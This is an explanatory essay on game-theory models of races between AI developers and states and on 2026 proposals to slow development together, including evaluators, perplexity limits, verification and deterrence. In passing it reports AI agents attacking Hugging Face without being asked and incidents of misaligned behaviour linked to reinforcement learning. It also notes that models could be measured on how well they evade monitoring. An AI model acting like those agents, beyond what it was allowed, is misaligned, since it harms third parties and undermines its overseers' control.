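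Nobody knows the real payoffs. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, which keeps its financial *L* low, though its staff could lose their lives. A reader of the essay also pointed out that leaders who expect advanced AI to cure ageing may put a very high value on building it quickly.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would want to keep going while its rivals paused. But it is only weak evidence, because advocating a pause is much easier than keeping to one.

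### Five factors that favour caution

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four change the payoffs. The table applies each factor to the worked example at *L* = 20, where caution requires 80% confidence before any of these changes.

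| Factor | One-point change | Confidence now needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both cautious: 5 to 6 | 67% |
| Low exposure | Cautious alone: −4 to −3 | 75% |
| Low advantage | Fast alone: 4 to 3 | 67% |
| Shared downside | Both fast: 0 to −1 | 75% |

At *L* = 10, no amount of trust is enough to make mutual caution stable. It becomes stable only if the payoff for mutual caution rises, or the payoff for being the only fast developer falls, by more than 1 in total.

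Market and legal pressures can change the payoffs in the race. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the payoff for caution, while fines and lawsuits lower the payoff for haste. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most likely reason that drug companies don't abandon safety to get to market first. They expect the pressures to be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm would fall on other people.

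They also question whether there is much of a race. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and sometimes end up ahead. If being first is worth little, a developer that is alone in rushing doesn't get all the benefits, so developers are less tempted to cut corners.

### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which teams can give up safety by degrees. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* = 1, a rival's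 success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. A high *µ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

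The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 2.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information about capability all raise the risk here. Information does so because teams can then see when cutting safety could decide the race. Suppose everyone's capability is public, *e* is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the second team can win only by giving up all safety. The leader then wins, with an 80% risk of disaster.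 With *µ* at 2, two teams that knew neither team's capability would both have stayed fully safe.

The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. When *µ* and *e* are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

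### When developers can watch each other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once. Information can have the opposite effect if developers can respond to each other, as they can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two companies can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety research does.

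The outcome depends on the risk that racing creates. Suppose the top speed is 1 and safety research moves at speed *g*. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of risk is not. Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and racing regardless of risk are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

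When the risk is below the first cutoff, both companies earn more if both race than if both pace. Neither wants a mutual slowdown, so this case is not a prisoner's dilemma, though it resembles one. The only losses in the model are the companies' lost profits, so a race that both companies prefer could still leave everyone else worse off.

There is no prisoner's dilemma in this model because each company sees immediately when the other speeds up and can do the same. But if a company can hide its newest models, it is again tempted to race, because it can build a lead before its rival finds out and keep that lead even if the rival starts racing too. For some middle levels of risk, the companies keep pacing themselves only if hidden progress would be discovered soon enough.

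Finding out sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can't restart once they stop, and that fear their rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With more trust, stopping at once can be an equilibrium, though each company has a reason to wait until it sees the other stop. Somewhat faster discovery makes waiting less risky and can destroy that equilibrium, but much faster discovery restores it.

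These results conflict less than they seem to. A developer may be tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close behind, but it gains nothing by trying to speed up in secret if its rivals would find out at once.

### More companies, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry devotes more to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hurt companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

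The worked example has the same feature. At *L* = 25, two fast developers average −1 each, so both would be better off if nobody built the AI. But if only one of them switched to caution, it would average −5.

In this model, giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few companies it can also make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make the race less safe in an industry with few companies.

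Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a quantitative model of a race between three companies. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field.

| | Length of period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
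| All follow the speed that maximises their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of arriving early so that the model would reproduce the race in that scenario. The other rows show what would follow if the scenario were right.

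Companies in this model speed up because each wants the prize for leading and ignores the losses its speed could cause the other two. Removing the prize alone closes about 91% of the gap in risk between the first and third rows. But if companies already count the full risk they create, removing the prize closes only 39% of the same gap. The two causes magnify each other, so no single percentage measures how much the prize matters.

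The models also differ on whether one company can slow the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with everything else they could lose.

### Races between states

States might care more about their position relative to rivals than companies do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses security, so both race. This payoff omits the risk of disaster, which is like setting *L* to 0. If both states have equal capability, each one's security is (1 − ψ) times that capability, so a mutual slowdown makes them more secure only if ψ is above 1. Otherwise, the case for slowing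 down depends on the omitted risk.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show when each description applies. Two states choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause safely. The model has four possible outcomes:

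- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Trust:** both racing and both pausing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause, because catastrophe would be so costly.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A pause is easier to sustain if winning the race brings a smaller advantage over the loser, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more plausible, citing surveys and open letters that show growing concern about losing control of AI. These are better evidence of the views of researchers and the public than of the few leaders who would make the decision.

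Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as one between two identical players, but acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. In a stag hunt, each additional player is another who might defect.

### Can calling it a race make it one?

People may respond more to their rivals than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned the player more immediately, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Unsafe choices were about as common when this chance could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%. Players chose unsafe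 development more often after their rival had done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they fell behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a shared disaster.

If developers mostly react to each other, telling them that a race is inevitable could help start one. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, Sonja Amadae, a professor who studies the influence of game theory, argues more broadly that people treat ruthless competition as the only rational choice because they learned to from game theory, and that this belief is self-fulfilling. She says that when she teaches the prisoner's dilemma in Finland, where trust is high, her students simply cooperate. Askell and colleagues similarly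 warn that their own method, which treats companies as if they cared only about profit, may encourage companies to behave that way.

In the worked example, this can happen at *L* = 20. A developer that is 85% sure its rival will be cautious will be cautious too. If talk of an unstoppable race lowers its confidence to 75%, it will work fast, and a rival that reasons the same way will also work fast, as the developer feared. Racing can have the same effect as talk of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races to protect itself makes its opponents more likely to race.

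At *L* = 10, however, a developer gets 6 by dropping caution while the other stays cautious, and 5 if both stay cautious. Changing the game's name doesn't change those payoffs. One reader replied to Amadae that game theory is a way to find which outcomes are stable when nobody can enforce trust, not advice to betray each other, and that ignoring the incentives wouldn't remove them. Amadae's claim that the theory treats one person's gain as another's loss is true only of zero-sum games.

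Amadae proposes that players can escape the dilemma by asking themselves whether they would cooperate if the other side already had. The question is also a good test of whether a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the developer would cooperate, it needs only assurance that its rivals will too. Otherwise, the payoffs have to change before it will cooperate.

Mistakes in either direction lower developers' payoffs. Two developers at *L* = 20 who wrongly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma will race and get 0 each instead of 5. A developer at *L* = 10 who wrongly trusts a rival to be cautious gets −2 instead of 2.

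## What would let rival developers and states slow down together?

A developer willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know what those rivals want. During 2026 the leading American developers publicly told each other that they wanted to slow down. They have found it harder to agree on what to measure, who should check, and what should happen to a company that breaks the deal.

### The proposals of 2026

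In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers pause together. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to the statement, competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. The statement set no limit and did not commit anyone to slowing down.

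*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, so that the evaluators can check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help, and those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

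Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. With current models to study, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would follow.

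On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, independent audits and board oversight among the commitments. For now, these voluntary commitments create no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, but Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

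The proposals became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on a series of limits and put safeguards in place before passing each one.

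| Proposal | What it would measure | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | Outside evaluators working inside the company | A report by the evaluators |
| White House accord | Whether safety controls work | The company, outside auditors and its board | No legal penalty |
| US legislation | Risks, and the speed of AI progress | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Penalties that Congress would have to set |
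| Common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Developers, under shared standards of transparency | A broken public promise |

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

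### The dispute over perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures only this stage. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Researchers calculate log-perplexity, also called loss, by showing the pretrained model text it has not seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* is always 1/2, log-perplexity is about 0.69 and perplexity is 2, which means the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower scores.

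Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Developers could therefore use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It works regardless of how much of the development AI did. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has remained useful while many other tests of AI have become obsolete.

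Kaplan's first objection is that a limit on perplexity would miss what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before o3.

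A developer could also cheat. Companies usually have a reason to inflate their models' test scores, but this limit would give them a reason to make the scores worse. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the measured loss rose while the finished model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. If the limit applied only to pretraining, companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

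Even honest scores may not be comparable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token, or log-perplexities, are 0.91 and 0.70. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic's models too early.

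Developers could measure loss in the same units by using one secret set of texts and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. This would not solve the problems posed by reinforcement learning or deliberately poor scores. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The choice of measure also determines who has to stop first, so companies have a reason to disagree about it even if they all want to slow down. As Fearon points out about treaties, the parties have to bargain over terms before they can worry about cheating.

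### Knowing what rivals want

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Common knowledge matters in a stag hunt. In the race example with a disaster cost *L* of 20, a developer should be cautious only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be. Suppose you are 90% sure that your rival wants mutual caution, but only 85% sure that a rival who wants it will trust you enough to act on it. You then put the chance that your rival will be cautious at 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, which is below 80%, so you work fast. A rival who reasons the same way also works fast, although both of you wanted to slow down. If a public statement raised the 85%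 to 95%, the chance would rise to 85.5%, and both of you could be cautious.

Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, they are in a stag hunt.

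We can't tell which it is from their words alone, because a company that meant to race would also want its rivals to think it wanted to slow down. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic is letting outsiders examine its work, and OpenAI said in September that it would put off selling shares to the public while it worked on safety. Martin also points out that AI stocks fell after the September statements, which gives companies a reason to keep going whatever their leaders believe.

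### Catching a breach in time

A party that secretly breaks a pact to slow down gains from it until the breach is discovered. With the payoffs of the first matrix and rounds of one month, mutual restraint yields 2 a month, racing in secret yields 3 and mutual racing yields 1. If discovery takes *k* months, the cheat gains 1 a month for *k* months compared with keeping the pact, then loses 1 a month for as long as the contest lasts. If δ is the probability that the contest lasts another month, the pact holds when δ^*k* is at least 1/2, which means the contest must have at least an even chance of still being open when the breach is discovered. Inspectors have six months to find it at δ = 0.9, but only three at δ = 0.8.

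Faster AI progress has left less time to coordinate a slowdown. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68, the range that Pachocki singled out, would have taken 11 months at the old rate. At the new rate it takes about seven weeks, so it could happen entirely between two yearly audits.

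Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a breach sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that evaluators monitor how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures for all three and plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them.

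Proof that a company is keeping to a pact can contain secrets that would help a rival break it. This difficulty has already appeared in an outside check of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Rivals who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, much as players have to trust a mediator.

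### Making the response believable

The simplest response to a breach is to start racing too. At *L* = 20, racing against a fast rival yields 0 and staying cautious yields −4, so the threat to race is believable. But if each fast developer adds its own 20% risk, racing back is the worse choice once *L* is above 20. A developer that fears disaster this much would not carry out the threat, and a rival that knew this could race without fearing retaliation.

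A fine would not require anyone else to take risks. At *L* = 10, a developer gets 6 by racing alone and 5 from mutual caution, so the expected fine has to be more than 1. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must be above 4, or 40% of the prize. Someone also has to collect it before the cheating developer wins the race. No company can fine another without a contract or a law, so the voluntary accord offers little assurance.

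Responses should also start small, because measurements are sometimes wrong. Suppose four companies each have a 5% chance of a false alarm every month. If the pact ended at the first alarm, it would have about a 9% chance of lasting a year. The first alarm could instead lead to a closer inspection, with penalties only if the inspectors confirmed a breach.

### Is a pact to slow down a cartel?

Antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a slowdown pact could be illegal. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption.

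Public statements can build the trust a pact needs, but a plaintiff could use them as evidence of collusion. Without legal protection, companies might not discuss limits in enough detail to make them work.

Opponents of a waiver fear it would protect a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also notes that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. A limit on everyone's speed would help the leader stay ahead.

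The companies' payoffs don't show whether a pact is good for everyone else, just as sellers' profits don't show whether their cooperation helps buyers. Suppose a slowdown leaves customers 3 units worse off through higher prices and delayed products, and cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. People outside the companies gain only if a disaster would leave them more than 30 units worse off. The companies have no particular reason to weigh these losses correctly, so there is a good case for a public body to set the limit.

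Regulators could instead publish guidance on what companies may discuss, without exempting them from the law. It might, for example, allow companies to share incident reports and safety tests but not prices or release dates. Guidance would give less protection than a waiver, since customers could still sue. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

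### Developers outside the pact

A pact between American companies doesn't bind a developer that never signed it. Suppose outsiders are three months behind the members, and the members cut their speed by half. If the outsiders keep up the old pace, they catch up in six months. If the members slow by only a fifth, catching up takes 15 months. It would take longer in both cases if outsiders advance partly by copying the leaders, because slower leaders give them less to copy.

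Amodei seems to have small reductions in speed in mind. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, and he hopes pacing can preserve the American lead.

Open-weight models pose a further problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, run or further train it, and no evaluator can follow all the copies. A limit on such models therefore has to apply before publication. Members could offer outside developers computing power, access to their safety research or something else for accepting the limit, or could ask chip suppliers and cloud companies to refuse service to those that reject it. An outsider that expects to gain 3 by catching up will want at least 3 to join, unless refusing becomes less attractive.

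The form of the limit matters to Chinese developers in particular. Suppose an American company's capability is 100 and a Chinese company's is 90. If neither may go above 110 until better safeguards exist, the Chinese company can catch up while the American one waits. If each may advance by only 5 a year, the gap stays at 10. The leader will tend to prefer a limit on speed and the follower a common ceiling, so both could want a slowdown and still fail to agree on one.

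### Agreement between the United States and China

Amodei ranks possible agreements between states by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. States would find it harder to agree on testing models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

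A first step would be a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei's November essay welcomes White House moves to set one up. A hotline doesn't limit AI development, but it lets a government explain an accident before the other side treats it as an attack. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China. The controls slow China even without an agreement, and the United States could offer to ease them in return for one. But China may see little point in an agreement that leaves it behind and still without the chips.

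Missiles are easier to count than AI models, which are files that anyone can copy. Inspectors would have to look at what developers need for training, above all chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. An operation of that size is hard to hide from anyone who tracks chip sales and electricity use.

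But developers may not need that much computing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted these models, even though some of them advanced the frontier. A model that needs a tenth of that limit takes only 2,900 chips for the same 100 days, and fewer as training methods improve.

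Inspectors could learn more from records of the training itself. A developer could save copies of a model throughout its training and let inspectors rerun stretches chosen at random. If 5% of the record were false, inspectors making 60 such checks would find a false stretch about 95% of the time. The checks would show whether the developer had trained the declared model as it said, but they would not detect a second model trained on undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need a count of all the large stocks of chips in the country. If Anthropic removed evidence from an American evaluator's report to keep it from competitors, neither government is likely to show such records freely to the other.

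### Deterrence without an agreement

States might restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its advantage over a treaty is that the two sides don't have to trust each other's promises.

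Deterrence requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to stop it. Suppose a secret project costs 2 and is worth 10 if it succeeds. A rival discovers it in time with probability *q* and, if so, destroys it with probability *s*. The project is worth starting unless *q* × *s* is above 0.8. If both probabilities are 90%, the product is 0.81 and deterrence just holds. If both are 80%, the product is 0.64 and the project goes ahead. Small training runs and copied weights lower both probabilities.

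The threat also has to be believable, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the threat is supposed to prevent. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for dominance through AI may look like ordinary commercial research until late. A nervous government could strike a harmless project, or race in secret because it expected to be struck anyway. States could reduce these dangers by agreeing on which projects would justify sabotage and by letting inspectors confirm that other projects were harmless, but they would need much of the verification that a treaty to slow down would require.
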